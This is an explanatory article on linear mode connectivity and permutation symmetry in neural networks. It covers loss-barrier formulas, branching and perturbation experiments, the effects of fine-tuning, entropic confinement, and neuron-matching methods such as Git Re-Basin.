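# Linear mode connectivity and permutation symmetry as evidence that training runs share endpoints

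## Loss barriers, neuron order and what it means for two runs to end in the same place

Two trained neural networks have linear mode connectivity when every weighted average of their weights performs about as well as the networks themselves. Researchers use this property to compare networks from separate training runs, and some take it as evidence that a training recipe leads to the same solution regardless of the random choices made in training. Others interpret the same measurements differently, partly because a network's neurons have no natural order, so two networks that compute the same function can still fail the test.

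A neural network turns an input into an output using a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights belong to neurons, which are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The loss measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. Training lowers the loss by stochastic gradient descent. The training program takes a small batch of examples, works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss on that batch, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this with the next batch.

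The training program draws the starting weights at random, shuffles the data, and often crops or mirrors images at random. A seed is the number that fixes these choices. A training run is one execution of a recipe with its own random choices, and its endpoint is the trained network it produces. A network with a million weights corresponds to a point in a million-dimensional space, called weight space, so we can ask where different runs end in that space and what the loss is at the points between them.

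Path dependence is the degree to which a run's outcome depends on the seed and other incidental details. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, explains why this matters. If a training recipe always gives the same kind of network, what a developer learns about one network should hold for the next, and two laboratories with similar recipes should get similar behaviour, even on inputs unlike the training data. If the recipe gives different kinds of network, someone has to examine each one, and a laboratory that wants to reproduce another's safe result may have to copy the procedure very closely. High path dependence also has an advantage, because a property that appears halfway through training is more likely to last, and early checks and corrections matter more. The post lists an abundance of low-loss paths between solutions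 that look different as one possible cause of low path dependence. Path dependence is also studied outside AI safety. *Same features, different encodings*, an abstract for a physics meeting, describes experiments that induce two different courses of learning on each of three simple tasks to study whether the outcome depends on the route.

### Four senses of "the same endpoint"

Two endpoints may have the same weights, lie in the same basin, give the same outputs, or use the same mechanism. A basin is a region of weight space where loss stays low along the straight line between any two trained networks. Networks use the same mechanism if they base their predictions on the same features of the input, which researchers test by checking which changes to the input leave performance unaffected.

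Independent runs almost never end at the same weights. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained the image classifier VGG-16 with two different seeds. In each layer, the cosine similarity between the two sets of final weights was between about −0.01 and 0.07, where 1 means the weights point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

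The outputs differ as well, though much less. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) reports that two independent runs of ResNet-164, another image classifier, gave different labels to 19.97 per cent of the test images in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes. Single networks of this kind were about 78.5 per cent accurate, so two of them could make many of their errors on different images. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) reports at most a 70 per cent overlap between the images that two of its deeper networks got wrong.

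Two models that agree on a test set may still use different mechanisms. One classifier could recognize cows by their shape and another by the grass, and they would label every photograph alike as long as cows and grass always appear together in the set. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post noted that anyone trying to show that two models are equivalent on nearly all inputs faces a heavy burden of proof.

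A loss barrier directly measures only whether two endpoints share a basin. Drawing conclusions from it about outputs or mechanism needs a further argument, and most of the disagreement in this field is about whether that argument holds.

### The barrier formula

Let a and b be the weights of two endpoints and let L be the loss. As t runs from 0 to 1, the point (1 − t)a + t b moves along the straight line from a to b. The loss barrier is

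B = max over t of { L((1 − t)a + t b) − [(1 − t)L(a) + t L(b)] }.

The expression in square brackets is what the loss would be if it changed linearly from one endpoint to the other, and B is the largest rise of the actual loss above that. B cannot be negative, since the difference is zero at both endpoints. Two networks are linearly mode connected when B is near zero. The average here is of the networks' weights, which gives one new network. There is much less reason to expect this to work than to expect averaging the two networks' predictions to work.

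Some papers subtract the plain mean of the two endpoint losses instead. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), does this on the condition that the two losses are about equal. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the test, also uses the plain mean, but measures error (the share of wrong answers) rather than loss. The choice matters only when the endpoints are unequal. For example, if the loss climbs evenly from 0.1 to 0.3, the weighted version gives a barrier of 0 and the plain mean gives 0.1. The discrepancy is at most half the gap between the endpoint losses, so it matters for small barriers and hardly at all for large ones.

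The barriers between independent runs are often large. Garipov and colleagues trained VGG-16 twice on CIFAR-10, and both endpoints had a training loss of about 0.04 and a test error of about 7 per cent. On the straight line between them, the training loss rose to 2.57, a barrier of about 2.5, and the test error rose to 90 per cent, the same as random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes. For two residual networks, the test error on the line peaked at 80 per cent (ResNet-158) and 66 per cent (Wide ResNet-28-10).

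Two networks joined by a flat line can still give different outputs, because the loss is an average over many examples and different mistakes can produce the same average. Garipov and colleagues took a nearly finished network, trained it further with a learning rate that rose and fell in short cycles, and saved a copy each time the rate reached its minimum. Training loss and test error were even lower on the straight lines between consecutive copies than at the copies themselves. Yet two networks from one such run gave different answers on 14.57 per cent of the CIFAR-100 test images. This figure may include copies that were not consecutive, so it does not cleanly measure disagreement within a basin, but it shows how much the answers of nearby networks can differ.

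### Two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons

A very small case shows how a barrier can arise between networks that do not differ in any way that matters. Network A has two neurons and computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

In network A, the first neuron has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and the second has incoming and outgoing weights of −1. Network B is A with the two neurons swapped. Both networks compute x, so with x as the target, their squared error is 0 on the inputs x = 1 and x = −1.

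If we average their weights and let c = 1 − 2t, both weights of the averaged network's first neuron equal c, and both weights of its second neuron equal −c. The network computes c·ReLU(cx) − c·ReLU(−cx) = c²x, so its squared error on either input is (1 − c²)².

| t | c | Averaged network | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | x | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25x | 0.5625 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25x | 0.5625 |
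| 1 | −1 | x | 0 |

At the midpoint, all four weights average to zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. The barrier is 1, even though A and B agree on every input and work in the same way. Undoing the swap gives B the same weights as A, so the line between them becomes a single point and the barrier disappears.

The same thing can happen in any layer of a larger network. Crisostomi gives the short proof. Let W₁ and W₂ be the weights of two successive layers, φ the function that each neuron applies to its sum, and P a matrix that reorders neurons. Because φ acts on each neuron separately, reordering before or after it makes no difference, and

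W₂Pᵀ φ(P W₁x) = W₂PᵀP φ(W₁x) = W₂ φ(W₁x).

Permutation symmetry means that shuffling the neurons of a layer doesn't change the network's output, as long as the next layer's incoming connections are shuffled to match. A layer with d neurons has d! possible orders (d × (d − 1) × … × 1), and the numbers for different layers multiply. For a single layer of 512 neurons, the number of orders has 1,167 digits.

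Training doesn't favour one neuron order over another, since the starting weights are random. Two runs could learn the same function and end at any two of these equivalent points, so a barrier between raw endpoints is poor evidence that the runs learned different things. To make the barrier informative, researchers first use neuron matching, which reorders one network's neurons to correspond as closely as possible to the other's, and then measure the loss along the line between the two networks.

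### Curved paths

Mode connectivity is a weaker relation than linear mode connectivity because it requires only some path of low loss between two endpoints, and that path need not be straight.

In the two-neuron example, even a curved path cannot avoid the loss barrier. Any continuous path from A to B changes the first neuron's incoming weight from 1 to −1, so the weight must pass through 0. At that point the first neuron contributes nothing and the second can respond to x = 1 or x = −1, but not both, so the average squared error is at least 1/2.

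With a spare neuron, the network can reach B with zero error all the way. The spare starts with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0, and the first neuron's outgoing weight gradually moves to it. Both neurons compute ReLU(x), so the total does not change. The first neuron now has no influence on the output, so its incoming weight can move to −1 without adding error. Next, the second neuron's outgoing weight moves to the first, the second neuron's incoming weight moves to 1, and the spare's outgoing weight moves to the second. Draxler and colleagues describe this procedure for a small network that computes "exclusive or", and offer it as one reason why networks with spare capacity should have connected solutions.

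In 2018 two groups independently reported such paths between image classifiers of realistic size. Garipov and colleagues took two networks with different random starts and joined them by a curve with one free point in the middle. Their program repeatedly picked a random position on the curve, computed the loss of the network there, and moved the free point to lower that loss. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, test error reached 90 per cent on the straight line between the networks, but on the smooth curve it never exceeded 7.01 per cent, the error of the worse endpoint. Draxler and colleagues used a technique from chemistry, placing a chain of intermediate networks between the endpoints and moving each at right angles to the chain to lower its loss. They added more networks where the loss between neighbours was too high. For their deeper networks the error rose by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10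 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100, and the paths became flatter as networks grew wider and deeper. They proposed that the low-loss points form a single connected region.

A path described as "flat" in these results can still have a loss several times higher than at its endpoints. On CIFAR-100, the training loss of DenseNet-40-12, one of Draxler's networks, rose eightfold along the path, from 0.010 to 0.081, though this is small compared with an untrained network's loss of 4.6.

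A curved path between two networks is also weak evidence that they are alike. Garipov and colleagues point out that for ReLU networks without batch normalisation (a rescaling step inside many networks), one can build a path of constant accuracy between any two equally accurate networks, however different. Shrinking all of one network's weights towards zero, and adjusting its constant terms to match, shrinks its output scores in proportion, so the top-scoring class stays the same. Growing the other network from zero in the same way completes the path. Accuracy stays constant except at zero, but the loss rises a good deal. The curves Garipov and colleagues found are not trivial in this way, because they also keep the loss low, but they pass through networks that make different predictions. Combining the predictions of one endpoint and a network less than halfway along the curve reduced errors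 as much as combining those of the two endpoints.

Draxler and colleagues note that if low-loss paths run from A to B and from B to C, joining them gives a low-loss path from A to C. However, the straight paths from A to B and from B to C can both have low loss even when the straight path from A to C does not. An example is Garipov's second kind of curve, which consists of two straight legs that meet at a trained bend. For VGG-16, test error stayed below 7.3 per cent along the legs, so the network at the bend had a good straight path to each endpoint, but there was no good straight path between the endpoints. Showing that many runs share a basin therefore requires testing the straight path between each pair.

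Later work has questioned how far the 2018 findings reach. Tian and colleagues object that the ImageNet networks in Garipov's paper came from the same pretrained model and so were not independent runs. The objection is fair for ImageNet, but Garipov's paper describes no connecting curve for that experiment. The group started from a pretrained ResNet-50, trained it for five more epochs and pooled the predictions of four networks. Tian and colleagues also found that the training script Garipov's group released uses the same seed by default, so two runs begin from identical weights. When they changed the seed and tried to connect the results, the training loss on the curve exceeded 1.15. The published curves may not have this problem, since Garipov's paper reports different random starts and different software. Tian and colleagues had little more success with Draxler's method. Four attempts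 on ResNet-20 gave peak losses between 0.52 and 1.65, compared with 0.03 in the original paper, where the search could replace a bad path with a detour through other networks.

Despite these doubts, experiments still find low-loss paths between independent runs. Tian and colleagues' new method moves one network towards another a few layers at a time and retrains it after each small step. It connected independent runs in all of at least ten repetitions on each of three architectures. Training loss stayed below 0.1 throughout, although test loss rose along the way for ResNet-18. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) reports similar paths for an image generator and for a model that matches pictures with captions, based on one pair of runs for each. It also reports that straight lines have so far worked between networks that share their early training, and between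 independent networks after neuron matching.

Researchers interpret loss barriers in three ways. Some hold that runs end in the same basin, up to permutation symmetry. Entezari and colleagues conjectured, as quoted by Crisostomi, that most trained networks belong to a set in which the networks' neurons can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them. Others hold that barriers are informative because they do not always vanish, and that a barrier between two runs shows that they learned different things. Sceptics of both views answer that a low barrier is little evidence of what either network learned, because it can arise without a shared solution.

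## Runs that share their early training

The case for a shared basin begins with networks that go through the start of training together. In a branching experiment, researchers train one network for a while, copy it, and finish the copies under different random choices. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* used it in this form:

1. Draw random starting weights and train the network for k steps.
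2. Copy the network.
3. Train both copies to the end of the recipe, each with its own data order and its own random changes to the images.
4. Measure the barrier between the two endpoints, in error rather than loss.

The branching point is the step k at which the copies separate. When k is 0, the copies share only their starting weights. Frankle and colleagues tried a range of branching points and counted two copies as connected if the test error on the line rose by less than 2 percentage points. The table gives the earliest branching point at which each network's copies were connected. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and ImageNet is a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes.

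| Network | Images | Earliest branching point without a barrier | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Start of training | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures are for test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 needed a longer shared phase and Inception-v3 never passed, so the result for the two largest networks depends on the choice of images.

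A late branching point also leaves the copies less time to move apart, which alone could lower the barrier. Frankle and colleagues checked this by training the copies for the full length after the split, whatever the value of k. The barriers stayed about the same.

On the strongest reading of the result, the basin a run ends in is settled early in training. After the first fifth of ResNet-50's training, the data order no longer changes which basin it ends in, at least as judged on test images. The group also compared the copies at intermediate steps and found that copies with connected endpoints had been connected at those steps too. The finding also helped to explain pruning, which removes most of a network's weights. The sparse networks that the group studied trained to full accuracy only when their copies had connected endpoints.

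The same numbers also support the opposite conclusion, that the outcome depends on the path. The copies in a branching experiment share their early training, while runs with different seeds go through the period before the basin is determined separately. The experiment gives no reason to expect such runs to reach the same basin and, if anything, suggests that they won't. Copies of ResNet-20 with identical starting weights end up separated by a barrier if their data order differs from the first step, but not if it differs only after step 2,000, so something in those 2,000 steps must determine the basin.

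Both conclusions can be true if early randomness determines which basin a run ends in and later randomness does not change it. The outcome is then path dependent, mostly because of what happens early in the run. To get its network into the same basin as another laboratory's, a laboratory would need a copy of the other network from early in training, but would not need to match the later data order. The experiment does not show whether networks in different basins differ in any way that matters, or only in the order of their neurons.

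### When the barrier appears

Measuring the barrier only at the end of training does not show when it arises. In *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024) copied ResNet-20 after 0, 1, 2 and 15 of its 160 epochs and tracked the training error on the line between the copies for the rest of training. Copies that split at the start had a wide stretch of high error between them throughout. Copies that split after one or two epochs descended together at first, but within 10 to 20 more epochs a lower barrier formed between them and stayed. Copies that split after 15 epochs had only a small barrier between them. This agrees with the table, where the threshold for ResNet-20 falls at about the fifth epoch.

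Singh and colleagues compare training to a descent down a mountainside with ridges at different heights. Two walkers who part near the top may end up on opposite sides of the mountain, but walkers who part lower down have at most a small ridge between them. Consistent with this analogy, the angle between the endpoints was larger for copies that split earlier. The analogy does not explain why the ridges are where they are.

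Their formula for the height of a barrier is more informative. Let d be the difference between the two endpoints' weights, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature in every direction. At an endpoint the slope is close to zero, so the loss nearby depends mainly on the curvature. If one estimates the loss on the line from each end, weights the two estimates by closeness, and assumes similar curvature at both ends, the barrier at the midpoint is

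B ≈ ⅛ dᵀHd.

A barrier can therefore be low either because the copies are close together or because they differ in directions along which the loss hardly changes. The second possibility matters here because Frankle and colleagues found that connected copies were still far apart in weight space.

Singh and colleagues report that the estimates are in the right range for ResNet-20, although the copies are too far apart for the approximation to be reliable. In their one-dimensional example, where the loss is (θ² − 1)² and the minima are at −1 and 1, the formula gives a barrier of 4, but the true barrier is 1.

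Connected copies may not agree more in their answers, either. In unpruned networks, Frankle and colleagues found no relation between the height of the barrier and the number of test images that two copies labeled differently. If a barrier marked a difference in what the copies had learned, we would expect copies separated by one to disagree more.

### Changing a single weight

After the split in an ordinary branching experiment, the copies receive different random choices at every step. A barrier could come from this steady supply of new randomness or from the network's own sensitivity at the moment of the split. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, separated the two by removing all the later randomness:

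1. Choose a starting network, with either random or pretrained weights.
2. Train it for t steps.
3. Copy it and make a small change to the weights of one copy.
4. Train both copies to the end with the same data order and the same random changes to the images, using computations that always give the same result.
5. Compare the endpoints.

When Kwok and colleagues skipped the change in step 3, the copies finished with exactly the same weights, so any barrier must come from that change. The change was either one extra training step, scaled to a chosen size, or random noise spread over all directions. The main experiments used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and measured the barrier in training loss.

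At the start of training, changing the weights by 0.01 per cent of their initial scale reliably produced a large barrier. Kwok and colleagues then changed fewer and fewer weights, and found that changing a single weight was enough. This disturbance is smaller than the rounding noise of ordinary hardware, so on many machines even two runs with the same seed could end in different basins.

The sensitivity fades quickly. The same changes had much less effect after about 125 of 25,000 steps, or 0.5 per cent of training. Past the halfway mark, only changes of about 10 per cent of the starting scale produced any barrier.

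The 0.5 per cent is consistent with the 3 per cent that Frankle and colleagues found for ResNet-20, because one small change is a milder test than thousands of steps with different data. When Kwok and colleagues repeated the older experiment, they found barriers at least as high as those in their own. Later in training, networks withstood random noise better than an extra training step. At the start, both kinds of change gave high barriers, which suggests that the early sensitivity comes from the state of the network rather than from any particular disturbance.

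These results support the view that early training determines which basin a run ends up in, and the outcome looks close to arbitrary. But a tiny change might only lead the copies to learn the same things with their neurons in a different order. Kwok and colleagues tested this with weight matching, which reorders one network's neurons to bring its weights as close as it can to the other's. This didn't lower the barriers at all, so they conclude that the diverged copies compute different functions.

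That conclusion is plausible but not proven, because weight matching can miss a neuron order that would remove the barrier. Kwok and colleagues reply that the method lowers barriers between independently started networks at least somewhat, so its complete failure on copies with the same start would be odd if neuron order were the cause. They also compared the copies' last-hidden-layer activations for the same images. The higher the barrier, the more these activations differed, and the more accurate the two copies' combined predictions were. Some difference remained even between copies with no barrier. These comparisons are better evidence of a functional difference than the barrier alone, though they don't identify which image features each copy uses.

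### What moves the branching point

The networks in Frankle's table all differ in size, design and data, so we can't tell from it why some need a longer shared phase. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) varied one factor at a time. They trained two networks from the same starting weights, with different randomness from the first step, and tested which factors produced a barrier. This measures the barrier at a branching point of zero rather than the threshold itself, but a training setup with no barrier there needs no shared training.

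The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, had a large effect on the barrier. Altıntaş and colleagues compared stochastic gradient descent with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Their simplest networks were linear, with no ReLU or similar function between layers. On MNIST, four-layer linear networks trained by gradient descent had a barrier of less than 0.1 percentage points of test error. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.005, the barrier was 48 points. At a rate of 0.001, it was again below 0.1 points with four layers, but 74 points with eight.

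Warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training, also lowers the barrier. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, trained with Adam at the higher rate, ten epochs of warm-up cut the barrier from 2.9 to 0.2 points. Since warm-up changes only the first 5 per cent of training, this is further evidence that the basin is determined early. Copies trained on different data orders may diverge less when the early steps are small. Singh and colleagues likewise measured smaller angles between their copies at a lower learning rate.

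Depth and ReLU together raised the barriers. Weight sharing, the use of the same weights at many positions in an image, as in the table's convolutional networks, also raised them. Altıntaş and colleagues isolated its effect by comparing a convolutional layer with a version that had the same pattern of connections but separate weights at each position. The version with separate weights stayed connected, while the convolutional one became less connected. A small network based on attention, the main component of transformers, also had barriers until the group reduced the learning rate to 0.001.

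For a given type of network, barriers also grew as the task got harder, from MNIST to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), even after adjusting for the lower accuracy on harder tasks. LeNet in Frankle's table was shallow, had no weight sharing and was trained on easy images. All three favor low barriers, so it would be a mistake to generalize from LeNet.

Kwok and colleagues looked for settings that would eliminate the early sensitivity. Extending warm-up from 2 to 20 per cent of training made ResNet-20 more stable, and using a wider network with fewer layers improved stability further. Combining the two changes gave the most stability, but a change at the first step still produced a barrier. Using Adam again reduced stability.

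The evidence on batch size and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training) is inconsistent. The main text of *The Butterfly Effect* reports that larger batches increase stability and weight decay reduces it, but its appendix reports the opposite for both. Altıntaş and colleagues found no significant effect from either. None of these claims is reliable until someone repeats the comparison.

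### Sharing all of pretraining

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained network further on a narrower task. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model share all of pretraining, which may be far longer than fine-tuning. If a longer shared phase always made runs more likely to end in the same basin, more pretraining should lower the loss barriers between the fine-tuned networks.

In image classifiers of moderate size, fine-tuning runs that start from the same fully pretrained network can have little or no barrier between them, even when one is slightly perturbed. Kwok and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and made a small change to the weights during fine-tuning. When the network had completed only 0.24 per cent of its pretraining, the barriers were similar to those in ordinary training. When it was fully pretrained, the barrier was 0.00 for every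 change up to 1 per cent of the scale of random starting weights. When they pretrained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 instead, the barrier was at most 0.01.

A very small change at the start of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 left the two connected endpoints 39.4 units apart in weight space, and a change a thousand times larger left them 40.4 units apart. Both copies ended in the same basin each time, but even the very small change affected where in the basin they ended.

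Language models behaved differently. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a set of reproductions of Google's early language model BERT, from copies saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of five tasks, the copy with the most pretraining gave the highest barriers. The two tasks were QNLI, judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and RTE, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

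They suggest that the longest pretraining may have fitted the model too closely to its pretraining data, which could make it brittle in fine-tuning. Their accuracy results count somewhat against this. After fine-tuning on QNLI, the copy with the most pretraining scored 91 per cent on the test, against 89 and 84 per cent for the others, despite its higher barriers.

The same thing happened with OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. Kwok and colleagues took copies saved after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training and fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Later copies gave higher barriers. An image transformer with an extra round of training on ImageNet also had barriers ten times as high as one of the same size without it, though a single pair of models can't establish a trend.

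Each fine-tuning result averages only two runs, and the study doesn't explain why the language models differ from ResNet-50. Still, the counterexamples refute the general rule. Shared training lowers the barrier in many settings, but one can't infer from the length of pretraining alone that two fine-tuned models will share a basin.

### Curvature along a flat line

Copies that share a basin may still not be at the same endpoint for practical purposes, and further training may not be able to carry one to the other's position. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) gives a reason for this. The loss can be flat along the path between two copies while the curvature around the path rises, making the path narrower in the middle than at its ends.

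Because training works in small batches, its steps are noisy and keep knocking the network off the path. Suppose y is the position along the path, x the distance to the side, and the loss is

L(x, y) = ½ g(y) x².

The loss is zero everywhere on the path, where x = 0, and g(y) is the sideways curvature. Off the path, the slope of the loss in the y direction is ½ g′(y)x², so each step downhill also moves the network slightly towards lower curvature. Noise of strength T keeps the average of x² at T/g(y). The average push along the path is therefore

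−(T/2) · g′(y)/g(y).

Di Carlo and colleagues omit the factor of one half, which doubles the push but leaves its direction unchanged. In their model, T rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size, and without noise there is no push. They call the effect entropic because it comes from the amount of room around the path, not from the loss on it.

If the process runs for long enough, the chance of finding the network at y is proportional to 1/√g(y). Quadrupling the curvature in one sideways direction only halves this chance. But a real network has many such directions and the factors multiply, so the same increase in ten directions would divide the chance by 1,024.

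Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this push toward lower curvature in a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They used Draxler's method to join independent runs with curved low-loss paths, and found that curvature rose away from the endpoints while the loss stayed low. They then trained networks that started partway along a path, putting them back on the path after every 15 steps. The networks drifted to an endpoint, and did so faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as the theory predicts. Near the end, they kept drifting even though the loss rose slightly.

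Di Carlo and colleagues' branching experiment with ResNet-20 is more relevant to shared early training. The loss barrier between the copies fell quickly as the branching point moved later, but the curvature along the straight line between them had a bump in the middle that persisted. They divided the highest value on the line by the lowest, for both loss and curvature. This ratio was larger for loss at early branching points and larger for curvature at late ones. ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern.

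This part of the evidence is less direct because Di Carlo and colleagues measured the push only on curved paths between independent runs. For branched copies, they inferred it from the bump in curvature. The two ratios also compare different quantities, and no known value of the curvature ratio marks where crossing becomes unlikely. Di Carlo and colleagues stress that even a strong entropic barrier makes crossing unlikely but not impossible.

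If the inference holds, branched copies can share a basin and still be separate endpoints. The randomness after the branching point determines where in the basin each copy settles, and the noise of training then tends to keep it there. The copies' weights can be averaged, so it is reasonable to call them one endpoint for that purpose. But flat loss along the line between them is not enough to show that the recipe has only one outcome, which also requires comparing what the copies do.

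## Independent runs compared after reordering their neurons

Some researchers claim that runs with different starting weights also reach the same basin if we ignore the order of their neurons. This is a stronger claim than the branching experiments can support. If it is true, much of what the seed determines is only the order of the neurons.

### The conjecture and its first evidence

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) put this forward as a conjecture in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*. People usually quote its informal version, but the formal one, which Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) reproduce in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, is more exact. Write π[θ] for the network θ after the reordering π, and B for the barrier. The conjecture is that there is a width h such that any network at least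 that wide has a set F of solutions, and a rule Q that gives each solution in F one reordering, with

B(Q(θ₁)[θ₁], θ₂) ≈ 0 for all θ₁ and θ₂ in F.

A network trained by stochastic gradient descent belongs to F with high probability.

The conjecture doesn't cover networks narrower than h, and it gives no value for h. It allows some trained networks to fall outside F and doesn't cover low-loss weights that training would never find. A barrier between two particular networks therefore can't refute it.

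Entezari and colleagues called the conjecture bold and presented their experiments as failed attempts to refute it. In one test, they found no statistical difference between the barriers separating independently trained networks and those separating randomly reordered copies of a single network. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) object in *Git Re-Basin* that this result fits the opposite conclusion just as well. Independent runs could end at many different solutions, separated by barriers that only resemble those between reordered copies.

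The direct evidence was narrower. Entezari and colleagues searched for a good neuron order by simulated annealing, which tries random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. The search could take days. It brought the barrier close to zero for wide networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, but Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues note in *REPAIR* (2022) that the barriers grew sharply with depth. Entezari and colleagues also proved that, with high probability, a suitable order exists for a random pair of sufficiently wide, untrained networks with one hidden layer.

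### How Git Re-Basin matches neurons

Ainsworth and colleagues replaced the slow search with three faster or more accurate methods. The first, activation matching, pairs neurons that respond alike. Its program runs both networks on the same training examples and records each neuron's output, or activation. Let zᵢᴬ and zᵢᴮ be the lists of activations in one layer for example i. The program looks for the reordering P that minimises

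Σᵢ ‖zᵢᴬ − P zᵢᴮ‖².

Expanding ‖zᵢᴬ − P zᵢᴮ‖² gives ‖zᵢᴬ‖² + ‖P zᵢᴮ‖² − 2 zᵢᴬ · P zᵢᴮ. Reordering a vector's entries doesn't change its norm, so only the last term depends on P, and the distance is smallest when Σᵢ zᵢᴬ · P zᵢᴮ is largest. The similarity score for neuron j in A and neuron k in B is the product of their activations on each example, added up over all examples. Σᵢ zᵢᴬ · P zᵢᴮ is the total of these scores for the pairs that P matches.

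Mathematicians call this a linear assignment problem: choose one entry from each row and each column of a table so that the total is as large as possible. It is linear because a pair adds the same amount to the total whatever the other pairs are. Here is a table for a layer of three neurons, with made-up scores:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
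| A3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

There are six ways to pair the neurons:

| Partner of A1 | Partner of A2 | Partner of A3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | B2 | B3 | 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.7 |
| B1 | B3 | B2 | 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.5 |
| B2 | B1 | B3 | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.1 |
| B2 | B3 | B1 | 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.3 |
| B3 | B1 | B2 | 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.3 |
| B3 | B2 | B1 | 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.7 |

The third choice is best, so the program would swap B's first two neurons. This leaves out the highest score in the table, 0.9, because that pair would use A2's only good match. A layer of 512 neurons has too many possible orders to list, but standard methods such as the Hungarian algorithm find the best one quickly. Each layer can be matched separately, because reordering one layer doesn't change the activations in any other.

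The second method is weight matching, which Kwok and colleagues tried on their diverged copies. It needs no data. By the same argument as before, bringing B's weights as close as possible to A's means maximising the sum of products of corresponding weights. For a network with two hidden layers and weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃, the quantity is

⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + ⟨W₃ᴬ, W₃ᴮP₂ᵀ⟩,

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The middle term contains both P₁ and P₂, because W₂ connects the two hidden layers. The value of a pair in the first layer now depends on the pairs in the second, so the layers no longer separate. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard from two hidden layers upwards, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always solves it and most computer scientists believe there is none. Even a guarantee of coming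 within a fixed factor of the best total is out of reach.

If the order of every other layer is fixed, however, the remaining layer is again a linear assignment problem. The algorithm relies on this:

1. Start with B's neurons in the order that training left them.
2. Pick a hidden layer at random and hold the other layers fixed.
3. Score every pair of neurons in that layer by the similarity of their incoming weights plus the similarity of their outgoing weights.
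4. Solve the assignment problem and reorder B's layer accordingly.
5. Do the same for the other layers, and keep going round until nothing changes.

The total never falls and the number of orders is finite, so the process has to stop. It may stop at an order that changing two layers at once would improve, though changing any single layer would not. When Ainsworth and colleagues shuffled a network, the algorithm recovered the original order exactly in three or four passes. It took 3 seconds for a small fully connected network and a little over three minutes for a ResNet-20 at 32 times its standard width.

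The third method starts from the weight-matching solution and uses gradient descent to look for an order that lowers the loss at the midpoint. It gave the best results by a fairly small margin, but required much more computation.

### Results on wide and thin networks

Ainsworth and colleagues trained pairs of networks with different starting weights and data orders. A network's width multiplier is its number of neurons or channels per layer divided by the number in its standard version.

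| Network | Images | Width multiplier | Barrier after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 512 | MNIST | 1 | Zero |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1 | Remains |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 4 | Close to zero |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 1 | Remains |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 32 | Zero |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 1 | A third of the barrier without matching |

The ResNet-20 result was the first demonstration of a zero barrier between independently trained residual networks. On MNIST, the test loss was lower at the midpoint than at either endpoint.

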